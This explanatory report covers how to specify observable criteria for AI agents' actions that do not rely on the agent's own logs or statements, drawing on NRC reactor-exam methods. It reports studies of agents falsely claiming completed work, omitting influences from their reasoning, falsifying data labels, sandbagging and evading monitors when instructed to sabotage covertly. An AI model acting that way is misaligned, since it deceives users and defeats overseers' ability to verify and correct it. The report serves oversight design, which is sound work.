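# Specifying Observable Criteria for Safe AI Actions Without Relying on the System's Own Account

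## Agents, their records and what counts as self-report

An AI agent is an AI model that acts on the world by calling tools, with limited human supervision. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses a similar definition but adds the ability to plan towards a goal. Firms and individuals use agents to send emails, pay invoices, edit files and run programs. When an agent finishes a job, it normally writes a message describing what it did, and the software around it keeps a log. A manager, customer or auditor checking the work usually starts from these two records and often has nothing else.

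A criterion for safe action is a written test that someone can apply to records of one kind of action, such as sending an email or making a payment. How reliable the result is depends on the records, especially on who wrote them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the position of an auditor who arrives after the run and has only the record left by the agent's software. A slightly broader version of this question recurs throughout the subject: what can someone conclude about an action if they did not see it and do not trust the agent's account of it?

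### One tool call, from request to reply

A language model on its own only produces output and cannot send anything or change a file. Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models, explains in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* that a model can output a tool call but needs a harness to execute it. The harness is the software that runs the agent. It passes messages to the model, executes its tool calls and usually writes the log. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

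An agent harness is sometimes confused with an evaluation harness, which is the older sense of the word. An evaluation harness gives a system standard tasks and grades the results afterwards. An agent harness operates during the task. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four requirements for an agent harness: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; an interface to tools; some management of what the model sees; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

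*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented teaching example of a firm whose agent reads a folder of documents, summarises it and emails files to people outside the firm. The firm's policy requires every external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant, which is a permission that an authorization server issues and records. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does.

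At 10:02:11, before the agent has sent anything, a user approves a grant for one recipient and one file, and the authorization server logs the approval.

The harness sends the model the conversation so far, along with a description of each available tool and the inputs it takes. The model never receives the code behind the tool. Its reply contains a tool call, a structured request that names the tool (here, one for sending email) and supplies the arguments (the recipient and the attachment). The email has not yet been sent at this point. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. The harness saves the reply, and the company that serves the model may also keep a copy of the exchange.

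The harness then reads the arguments from the reply and runs the operation, turning the text into an action. A new entry in the agent's log, stamped 10:02:14, lists the recipient, the hash and the grant number. The email must pass through the mail gateway, which handles all external email and is maintained by a different team in the firm. The gateway computes the attachment's hash itself and logs the delivery at 10:02:15.

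The mail system returns a success code or an error to the harness, which logs it as a tool result and includes it in the next message to the model. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message, such as "I sent the summary as asked." The model's only information about the delivery is the text the harness passed on, so if the harness cut the response short or lost an error, the closing message can be wrong even though the model accurately reported what it received.

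A trace is the time-ordered list of actions and results in such a run. A modern harness can record the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its replies, and every tool call with its arguments and results (*Agentic process evidence*, 2026). Many traces contain less. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that includes a database call but not the query or the data returned, so a reader can tell that the call happened but almost nothing about what it did.

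### Self-report as a matter of authorship

Self-report is evidence that the model or its harness writes, including closing messages, explanations, written reasoning and logs. Whether evidence counts as self-report depends only on who wrote it, not on whether it is true, how technical it looks or whether anyone meant to mislead.

Dai and colleagues sort the passages in an agent's record by author: the agent itself, whose own words they call narration; the harness, when it files a tool's output; or a party outside both. Narration is the easy case, since few people would take an agent's statement that it paid a bill as proof of payment. Tool output is harder because its content came from somewhere else, such as a mail system or a bank. But the reader has only the harness's copy of the bank's response, and a harness that altered or invented the response could leave an entry that looks exactly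 the same.

*Hearsay* therefore uses two standards. A passage is "corroborated" if it is anything other than narration, so tool output qualifies. It is "witnessed" only if someone outside the harness wrote it. For a reader who does not trust the harness, only the second standard is useful, and tool output in the harness's own log counts as self-report. The records of one email then divide as follows.

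| Record | Where the content came from | Who wrote it down | Self-report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing message that the email went out | The model | The model | Yes |
| Tool call with recipient and attachment, in the agent's log | The model | The harness | Yes |
| Mail system's response, in the agent's log | The mail system | The harness | Yes |
| A user's click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window | A person | The harness | Yes |
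| A user's approval of the grant | A person | The authorization server | No |
| Delivery entry with recipient and hash | The gateway | The gateway | No |

Self-report, as defined here, can include the record of a person's approval. In both approvals, a person may have looked at the email and agreed to it. But the software under examination recorded the one given in the chat window, so a reader who doubts the software also has to doubt its record of the click.

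Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that stores each session's log outside the harness so that the log survives a crash. The harness still writes the entries, wherever they are stored. A proxy that handles some of the system's tool calls is better placed for a checker's purposes. It fetches the credentials from a vault and contacts the outside service itself, and the harness never handles those credentials. A component in that position could keep its own record.

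Sealing a log does not help with authorship either. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, can expose later edits if someone else holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. It does not ensure that the entries were true to begin with or that the writer included everything. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) makes the same distinction between a log's integrity and its completeness.

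An accurate log belongs in the same class as a false one because accuracy depends on whether the log matches the events, and the reader has only the log. Zhao makes the argument with two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants, and its log lists both. In the second, it also sends a third email without a grant, and the log omits it. The two logs are identical, so someone who reads nothing else has to give the same answer in both cases, and either "every email had a grant" or "one email lacked a grant" would be wrong in one of them. The only safe answer is that the log cannot show whether every email had a grant, even if the first history is the real one and the log is perfect. The argument does not assume dishonesty, since a software fault that drops an entry has the same effect.

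Older fields have met this problem. To check whether a company's books leave anything out, auditors start from sources such as third-party confirmations and trace them into the books. In computing, the kernel (the protected core of an operating system) writes the audit trail for the programs it runs. Agents mostly lack such an arrangement. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the audited process writes an agent's transcript itself, into files that its own tools can modify. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 at the earliest, but Zhao notes that it does not specify which records are needed, or who must write them, to settle a particular claim.

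Self-report is still useful. The harness's log is usually the fullest account anyone has, while a mail gateway handles a recipient and a file but has no record of why the agent chose them. In addition to the log, an investigator needs a second writer, a party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging built into the agent's runtime from logging by interception at its outer boundaries, and a second writer uses interception. There is always somewhere to put one because, as Dai and colleagues observe, a harness has to call the model and act on its environment. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design of this kind, in which a separate process compares the agent's own files with the records of three independent interceptors after the session.

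Whether a log's writer counts as "outside" depends on whom the reader distrusts. In Zhao's example, one team in the firm exports the authorization server's log and another exports the gateway's. Both are independent of the agent and the team that runs it. A customer who distrusted the whole firm would need a log written by a party the firm does not control.

The same reasoning applies when a provider runs part of the work. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers execute the call and return an account of what ran. Because the provider is doing the harness's job for that call, its account should be treated like a harness's log.

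### Stopping an action and judging it afterwards

A monitor is the program, model or person that applies a criterion to the records. Monitoring takes place during the run, so it can stop an action, while auditing takes place afterward and can only assess actions already taken.

During a run, a monitor can intercept a tool call before it executes. Nian and colleagues describe a check at this point that allows the call, blocks it, or holds it until a person decides. In the email example, such a check could compare the recipient and the attachment with the grant and hold the message if either doesn't match. It could not establish whether the email arrived, because nothing has been sent yet.

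An auditor who looks at the case the next day has more evidence, including the gateway's delivery entry and possibly a complaint from the recipient, but cannot unsend the email or recover a detail that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues define auditing as using the available evidence to reconstruct behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility. They use "auditability" to mean that a system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. A firm has to arrange for that evidence before the run.

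The two activities also depend on each other. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or worked around the policy. A monitor that records what it blocked provides the missing information, but if the monitor is part of the harness, its record is again self-report.

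People can also inspect an agent before it runs by reading its configuration, which can reveal, for instance, that nothing stops the agent from emailing any address. Zhao notes that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but finding out what it did requires a record of the run.

### One action or a whole system

A third party cannot check the claim "Our agent is safe" against records, because it does not specify a policy, a period or which records would count for or against it. Zhao therefore rejects it as a checkable claim before opening any log. Developers do argue that whole systems are safe, in documents called safety cases, but those arguments draw on much more than action records.

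A criterion tests only whether a single action, such as an email or a payment, stayed within stated bounds. An agent could pass every criterion its operator had written and still do damage through a kind of action nobody had thought to cover. Conversely, a single failure may come from a mistyped address and reveal little about the system as a whole. A claim about many actions, for example that every external email in March had a grant, falls between a judgement on one action and a judgement on the whole system. It needs evidence that the records caught every email, as well as a judgement on each.

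Some rules also don't fit the format. Nian and colleagues limit their method to rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as a requirement that a user approve a tool before the agent uses it. They leave out rules like "do not disclose information that could identify the customer", because applying them means interpreting what an email says.

For the actions that fit, a criterion has three parts. The triggering condition is the event or state that makes the criterion apply, such as an attempt to send an attachment to an outside address. The indicator is the observable behaviour or quantity used to judge the action, with limits that separate a pass from a failure. In this example, the indicator is whether the recipient and file match a grant that a person approved beforehand. Confirming feedback is an observation, made after the action, of whether its intended effect occurred,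 such as a delivery entry in the gateway's log.

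## What an agent's statements and reasoning can prove

The easiest evidence to get about an action is text the model wrote. This includes the agent's closing message, any explanation it gives when asked, and the reasoning that many recent models write before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates all of this text a few characters at a time, based on the text that came before. This process doesn't check a sentence like "I sent the summary" against the mail system's records. The sentence may well be true, because an earlier tool result makes it the likely thing to write, but it can also be false, and researchers have measured how often.

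### Closing messages

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents accurately describe how much work they have done. The researchers gave twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service, and ran each job 20 times per model. One model refused three of the jobs. The files were short enough for every model to take in, and the instructions did not pressure the agent to cheat. A program then checked the tool calls and counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

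In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. Grok 4.6 mostly didn't mention the gap, while Claude Opus 5 always either admitted it (25 runs) or claimed to have read everything (36 runs).

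Across all models, 366 runs touched every file and 409 falsely claimed to have done so. Even if all 366 complete runs claimed completeness, fewer than half of the claims would have been true.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of a database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures they told the customer that the job was done, for example that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of one. But agents succeeded in the other 8,146, so most claims of success were probably true. If every successful run ended with such a claim, about 7% of the claims were false, and the share is higher if some did not. Because that share depends on how often agents fail, the same claim is much more reliable in some kinds of work than in others, and someone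 who has only the claim can't tell how reliable it is.

Advani also found that false claims of success made up 45% of failures in airline customer service tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result. But the telecom tasks could differ in other ways too, and Advani calls for testing more settings of this kind before drawing a causal conclusion.

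An agent may make a false claim for several reasons. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examined agents that move around and handle objects, some of which reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task, and their behaviour was consistent with either explanation. Training may also contribute if it rewards work that looks finished. Reports of models claiming actions they never took go back at least to 2025, when the research organisation Transluce investigated OpenAI's o3 model.

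Newer models can report their work more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test for misleading final responses in coding tasks, such as false reports of completed actions. On tasks that OpenAI had selected to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A lower rate makes final responses more informative on average, but an agent's statement that it sent a particular email still doesn't prove that it did.

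### Explanations and confessions

When someone asks an agent why it did something, the model writes new text based on whatever remains of the conversation, without a record of the computation behind the earlier action. The explanation is therefore a reconstruction, even when it isn't misleading, and it can repeat an earlier falsehood. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. OpenAI reports that, when asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

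Developers have tried to make these answers more honest through training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After giving its main answer, the model receives a request for a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model, which scores outputs during training, grades the report only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting to a broken rule does not lower that reward.

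In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong, and then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI's headline result is that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

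Confessions can also be false. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a secondary account of the research, gives results for five tests of hallucination (making up facts). The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, and confessed to a hallucination that had not happened in 11%. It therefore admitted most of its hallucinations, but roughly one in five of its confessions was false. This calculation is approximate because the published percentages add up to only about 95%.

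OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and attributes almost all the missed violations to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. Honesty training has trouble with such errors. Anthropic compared several honesty techniques on models that make statements they believe to be false, and found that training on general anti-deception data and prompts that encourage honesty worked best. It describes the ideal model as truthful to the best of its knowledge, but such a model would still report that an email had gone out if the mail system returned a success code and then lost the message.

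### Reasoning written before the action

A model writes its chain of thought before it acts and uses that text as it works, so the text can influence the action in a way that an explanation written afterwards cannot. But the model can also respond to something in its input without mentioning it, and some experiments suggest that models often settle on an answer early and keep writing reasoning anyway. If developers reward only the final answer in training, nothing directly pushes the reasoning to be complete.

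Researchers usually test for omissions by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as having influenced the answer and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the reasoning mentions the hint.

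In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning mentions the hints they use. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also found that when models had learned during training to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

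Young repeated the main test on twelve open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. The study used 498 questions and six types of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. The type of hint also made a large difference. (A sixth type, which only reordered the options, produced too few switches to compare.)

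| Hint | Content | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question give this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grading key | The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Leaked key | Unauthorised access revealed this option as the answer | 79.4% |

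These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures acknowledgement. Young used one AI model as the main judge. A second method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A faithfulness rate from either study can't be used as the error rate of an agent at work, but both studies show that reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer, and that this isn't rare.

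A model's final answer leaves out more than its reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the same set of responses for words related to the hints. Of 10,506 responses that followed a hint, 32.4% had such words in both the reasoning and the answer, 55.4% only in the reasoning, and 11.8% in neither. The models were told to select one option, so some answers may have omitted the hint only because they were short. The search also counted common words such as "source" and "pattern", which may have appeared by chance. Even so, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the mentions.

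Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies it with different reasoning each time.

A more important limitation is that most of these tests use simple questions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that they do not separate a model's tendency to write down its reasoning from its need to do so. A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing out any reasoning. It may need to write out its reasoning to carry out long, complicated sabotage, in which case the plan would appear there. Written reasoning could therefore still help catch serious misconduct, even if a model scores poorly on a hint test.

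### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a monitor can detect misconduct from what it sees. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this from faithfulness. Reasoning that omits some influences is not fully faithful, but it can still contain a readable plan to deceive the user, which is enough for a monitor to detect the misconduct.

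OpenAI measures monitorability with tests it introduced in 2025. An agent carries out a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about the agent's behavior, such as whether it exploited a loophole in a coding test or whether a planted hint changed its answer. Some monitors see the reasoning without the actions, some see the tool calls, their results and the final output without the reasoning, and some see everything. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in much smaller models. In some of its examples, the reasoning spelled out the link to a planted cue, but the final answer omitted it.

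This is good evidence for keeping and reading the reasoning, but OpenAI's tests did not compare self-report with independent records. The "actions" in those tests are the tool calls and results from the agent's own run, which in practice usually means the harness's log. No monitor received a record like the mail gateway's. Some of the questions are also about what influenced the agent rather than what it did, which puts a monitor without the reasoning at a disadvantage.

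The advantage may also be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, even when nobody has asked it to hide anything. Most of the decline comes from shorter reasoning, which is sometimes empty or nearly so, and much of the gap closes when OpenAI compares reasoning of equal length. The gap persists on a few tests in which a change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the change, making the influence hard to detect.

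Astra's actions, however, gave monitors more evidence than Sol's did. OpenAI sees a real improvement in some tests, where Astra's final answers disclosed more of what had influenced them, but attributes part of the higher score to errors by the monitor or the grader.

OpenAI also tested whether users could dictate the style of the reasoning, for example by asking for lower-case letters only. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The more easily a model can shape its reasoning on request, the less anyone can infer from reasoning that looks innocent. When OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage covertly, it sometimes evaded monitors, but monitors that saw its actions detected far more of the sabotage than monitors that saw only its reasoning.

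OpenAI notes that its evasion findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also says that further declines of this kind would soon make it much less confident in its current monitoring. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a more pessimistic commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, predicts that reading the reasoning will very probably stop serving its present purpose within a year.

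It is unclear why Astra gained more control over its reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which reuse the same layers several times and so can do more computation without writing text. The experts Fortune spoke to worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause the increase in Astra's control. Whatever the cause, a criterion that depends on readable reasoning could stop working when the developer releases a new model, even if the agent's job stays the same.

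### The argument from intent

OpenAI also makes the best argument that outward records are not enough. A model that does badly on a piece of safety research may lack the ability, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its actions could look the same either way, so, the argument goes, anyone who cares about intent needs the model's own account.

Many criteria don't depend on the agent's intent. An email sent without a grant breaks the firm's policy whether the agent meant to leak the file, mistyped the address or followed an instruction hidden in a document. Smyth and colleagues could likewise measure false claims without inferring a motive, because they only had to check whether the agent had done the work it reported. OpenAI expects that, for many severe types of misconduct, highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag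 without seeing the agent's reasoning.

Self-report also settles questions of intent less often than the argument implies. Reasoning that sets out a plan to deceive someone is strong evidence of such a plan. But a model whose reasoning contains no plan may still have had one that it didn't write down, and the hint experiments show that models do leave out things that affect their answers.

The hint experiments show another way to learn why a model behaved as it did. The researchers identified the hint's influence by comparing the model's answers with and without it, so they did not need the model's own account. An investigator can similarly rerun an agent's task with one feature changed, such as a different recipient or no mention of a deadline. This takes many runs and a faithful copy of the original situation, and it shows what the behaviour depends on, which is not quite the same as what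 the model intended. For sandbagging in particular, the model's reasoning may still be the best evidence available. That is a good reason to collect it, but not to use it for criteria that outward records can settle.

### Leads, admissions and proof of compliance

Self-report works well as a lead. Investigators can use a confession or a suspicious line of reasoning to decide where to look, and if it is wrong, they mostly just lose the time spent checking. Investigators of incidents in 2026 used reasoning traces this way. The absence of a lead is much less informative, because an auditor who examined only the runs with suspicious reasoning would miss every violation that the model had left unmentioned.

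An agent's self-report is stronger evidence when it counts against the agent, but it is still not conclusive. If training favours reports of success, an admission of failure goes against that training and deserves more weight than a denial. Confession training reduces the pressure to report success, so admissions become more common, but judging by the hallucination tests, some are false. An admission is enough to hold a payment or open an investigation. Before concluding that the agent broke a rule, a checker should look for the missing grant or the wrong recipient in a record that someone else kept.

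Two self-reports can also contradict each other. In the file reviews, the agent claimed in its closing message that it had covered every file, but the log had no record of some files. Either the message was false or the log had lost an entry. A checker who distrusts the harness may not be able to tell which, but can no longer use the message and the log together to show that the review was complete.

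An agent's statements and reasoning cannot prove that it complied, because proof would require text that a model writes only when it has complied. In the file reviews, agents claimed full coverage after more than half of the incomplete runs, and Advani found that customer-service agents confidently claimed completion whether or not their actions had succeeded. Even if such claims were right about 93% of the time, a firm would still receive about 70 false confirmations in every thousand. A manager could reasonably use them to decide which cases to check first, but not to confirm that a particular refund had reached a customer.

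The one partial exception is a job that produces only text the checker already has. A checker can verify the letter with 12-word and 18-word sentences by counting the words, without relying on the model's numbers or its admission.

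## The parts of a checkable criterion

A criterion for an agent's action has to be based on behaviour that someone other than the agent can observe. Examiners who license nuclear reactor operators have long faced a similar problem, because an applicant's confident explanation doesn't show that the applicant can run a plant safely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a written method for designing tests of what operators do.

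Revision 12 of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021) has applied to licensing exams for reactor operators since March 2022. In one part of the exam, a small crew of applicants runs a simulated control room, usually for 60 to 90 minutes, while pumps, valves and instruments fail. Every scenario includes at least two critical tasks, which are actions the crew must perform correctly to keep the plant and the public safe.

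Examiners rely on actions they can verify. An applicant who responds to a failure only by phoning a colleague to operate equipment elsewhere in the plant gets no credit for handling it, because the call doesn't show whether the applicant can use the controls.

### What makes a task critical

A critical task has to matter to safety in the particular scenario. It may restore a safety function such as core cooling, carry out an essential step of an emergency procedure, or prevent a new threat to the plant. Starting a safety system by hand counts only if its automatic start has failed.

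The task must also have four elements. In the NRC's wording, CT stands for critical task.

| Element | NRC wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating cue | "An expected signal or notice" | An alarm, reading, message or procedure step indicates when to act |
| Performance feedback | "performance feedback must be available to at least one member of the crew" | The crew can tell that its action had an effect, or that its inaction is making things worse |
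| Success path | "It must be possible to accomplish the CT during the scenario" | The failures in the scenario leave some way to do the task |
| Measurable performance standard | "boundary conditions that clearly identify at what point a CT must be accomplished" | Examiners can see the expected action and tell whether it came in time |

The last element, the point at which an action is too late, is the hardest to write. The NRC gives the example of an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still comply, because the instruction sets a pressure for when to act but no limit on how late the action can be. A rule that an agent must get approval for large refunds has the same gap, since an approval that arrived a week after the refund would satisfy it.

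The method also excludes some standards that sound reasonable, such as whether an applicant understood a reading or observed that a system responded as expected, because examiners can't measure them objectively. Classifying the severity of an emergency has a cue, a success path and a measurable standard, but it isn't a critical task because the applicant gets no feedback on whether the classification was right.

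*Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Kolb and Scheetz, 2017) sets out the previous version, Revision 11, which had four elements, namely safety significance, an initiating cue, a measurable performance standard and performance feedback. Revision 12 moved safety significance into a separate step and added the success path. Revision 11 already covered part of this idea by telling exam writers not to call a task critical if no action would work. A draft that Tindell (2019) circulated in *Summary of October 15, 2019, Public Meeting with Industry Operator Licensing Representatives* to make grading more consistent still left the success path out of its list of elements.

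Revision 12 also changed how exam writers choose limits, which the NRC calls boundary conditions. For the pump example, Revision 11 suggested adding an agreed tolerance, such as 200 psi. Revision 12 lists preferred limits, including the point where the plant loses a safety function or the crew has to switch to a different emergency strategy. If none is practical, the exam writer can use an alternative, such as a reasonable time that the chief examiner and the plant agree on.

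### What justifies a limit

*Critical Tasks*, a 2026 set of NRC training slides by Tindell, gives an example of a limit without a stated reason. A reactor has a leak in its torus, a ring-shaped chamber that holds a pool of water. A steam-driven emergency pump releases its exhaust into that pool. If the water level fell below 10.75 feet, exhaust steam would enter the air space above the water. The critical task is to shut down the pump before the level falls below 9.58 feet.

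An examiner can easily see whether an operator presses the trip button, but the limit is harder to justify. An operator who waited until the level reached 10 feet would pass, even though the stated harm begins at 10.75 feet. Tindell asks exam writers what justifies the limit, but the slides contain no answer.

There may be a good reason for the difference. The crew needs time to react after the level passes 10.75 feet, and the structure around the reactor may tolerate some steam. But the time available depends on how fast the level falls. At a tenth of a foot per minute, the crew would have about 12 minutes before the level fell the 1.17 feet between the two figures. At a foot per minute, they would have just over one minute. A written justification would need to explain why the plant can tolerate the steam released in that interval, or identify another event that makes 9.58 feet the right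 place to stop.

Another of Tindell's examples gives two time limits and the reason for each. In some reactors, a broken steam generator tube lets radioactive reactor water leak into the steam system, and the crew has to isolate the damaged generator. One plant allows 15 minutes after a steam dump valve opens by mistake, based on its criteria for declaring a site area emergency. The other allows 70 minutes after the crew enters the tube-rupture procedure, based on an assumption in the plant's safety analysis report.

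Both limits could be sound. They start from different events and come from different analyses, so the shorter one isn't necessarily stricter. A third plant that copied either number would need to check that the reason for it applied there. Similarly, a firm that copied another firm's $500 approval threshold would need to find out why the first firm chose it and whether that reason applied to its own case.

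The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025) allows alternative limits only if they are not arbitrary. For the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024), staff audited 14 operating tests from 2022 and 2023. The tests contained 27 critical tasks with alternative limits, and the auditors judged six of those limits arbitrary. All six were time limits with no obvious basis. For two of them, the only recorded reason was "agreement by management".

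The other four came from a single test, which its writers had developed before the NRC gave extra guidance on alternative limits. They recorded that the plant's exam developer and the chief examiner had agreed on the times, but not why. Revision 12 partly explains the missing reason, because it calls for a reasonable time and an agreement but doesn't explicitly require a written basis for the time. The review recommended adding that requirement.

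This was a small audit by the agency that wrote the method, and it concluded that exam writers generally applied the method consistently. But it shows that two people can agree on a precise number without leaving a third person any way to judge it. An agent's criterion should therefore give the reason for each limit in the same document as the limit.

### A test that someone can fail

Tindell tells exam writers that "the crew must be able to fail." The auditors had found two critical tasks that seemed impossible to fail. The limit for one involved instabilities in the flow of water and steam, and the reviewer doubted that the simulator could produce them. In the other, the crew had to finish the task before completing a procedure step, but couldn't complete that step without doing the task first.

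Test results alone may not reveal that a task is impossible to fail, because most applicants pass good tasks too. Across 75 operating tests, examiners recorded only 11 critical performance deficiencies, the category that covers failures of critical tasks.

An agent may pass a criterion only because another system blocks the violation. Suppose a criterion forbids refunds larger than the original payment, but the payment company automatically rejects any such refund. If the checker looks only at completed refunds, the agent will pass every time, even if it tried to refund ten times the price. To test the agent, the checker would have to look at the refunds it requested.

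Under the NRC's exam rules, if an applicant starts to make a mistake and a colleague corrects it, the examiner grades the applicant as if the correction had not happened. A firm could likewise count a blocked refund as a failure by the agent, even though the shop lost no money.

A limit can also be too hard to meet. Tindell advises setting it for "competent applicants, not heroes", so an ordinary qualified crew should be able to act in time. For an agent, a limit should allow for routine delays such as a slow payment service or a manager at lunch. A criterion that fails many acceptable actions gives readers a reason to ignore failures, including the ones that matter.

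### What carries over to AI agents

The critical-task method comes from reactor operator exams, and this report applies it to agents by analogy. AI researchers have borrowed a different part of those exams. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models on written questions about engineering fundamentals, using the 80% pass mark that applies to human candidates. The test measures knowledge and involves no control-room actions.

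Some AI work uses similar parts. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) uses yes-or-no criteria specific enough for a human auditor to judge from the trace alone. "Does the response cite the regulation it is applying?" is specific enough, but a question about compliance with every relevant financial regulation has to be split into narrower questions first. A criterion can be "not applicable" if its precondition is not met, so the precondition works much like the NRC's cue. However, an answer based on the trace alone may still depend on the system's own account.

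*Claw-Eval* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, is closer to the simulator exam. Evaluators write the tasks in advance, so they know what should happen and where to look. The method divides each task into items that someone can verify independently, such as whether a required file exists or whether a forbidden action appears in a service's audit log, and stores the evidence behind each verdict.

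Reactor examiners choose the failures and their timing, so they know when each cue will appear. With a shop's deployed agent, a customer can ask for a refund at any time and in any words, perhaps when nobody expected it, so the checker has to find this trigger in the records before judging the agent's response. If the records omit the trigger, the checker may not know that the criterion applied.

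Examiners can't plan for everything. In one of Tindell's examples, an applicant accidentally cuts the plant's electrical power, and the plant automatically starts the cooldown that was meant to be the critical task. If an applicant's mistake threatens safety, the NRC lets examiners designate a new critical task after the scenario, using the same criteria for what counts as critical. A firm can similarly write a new criterion after an incident and use it to assess the agent's earlier action.

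Examiners also watch the control room, so they know who pressed a button. They take their own notes and can have the simulator record pressures, levels and other readings at set intervals. Nian and colleagues argue that a defensible audit verdict needs five things: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, which component was responsible, and what protects the supporting record from tampering. An examiner gets much of this by watching, but when no one is in the room, other records have to supply it.

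The NRC requires feedback so that the crew can respond in time, and the crew doesn't need to know how close it is to the limit. By contrast, feedback that confirms an agent's action is for the checker, who can't rely on the success message that the harness passes to the agent.

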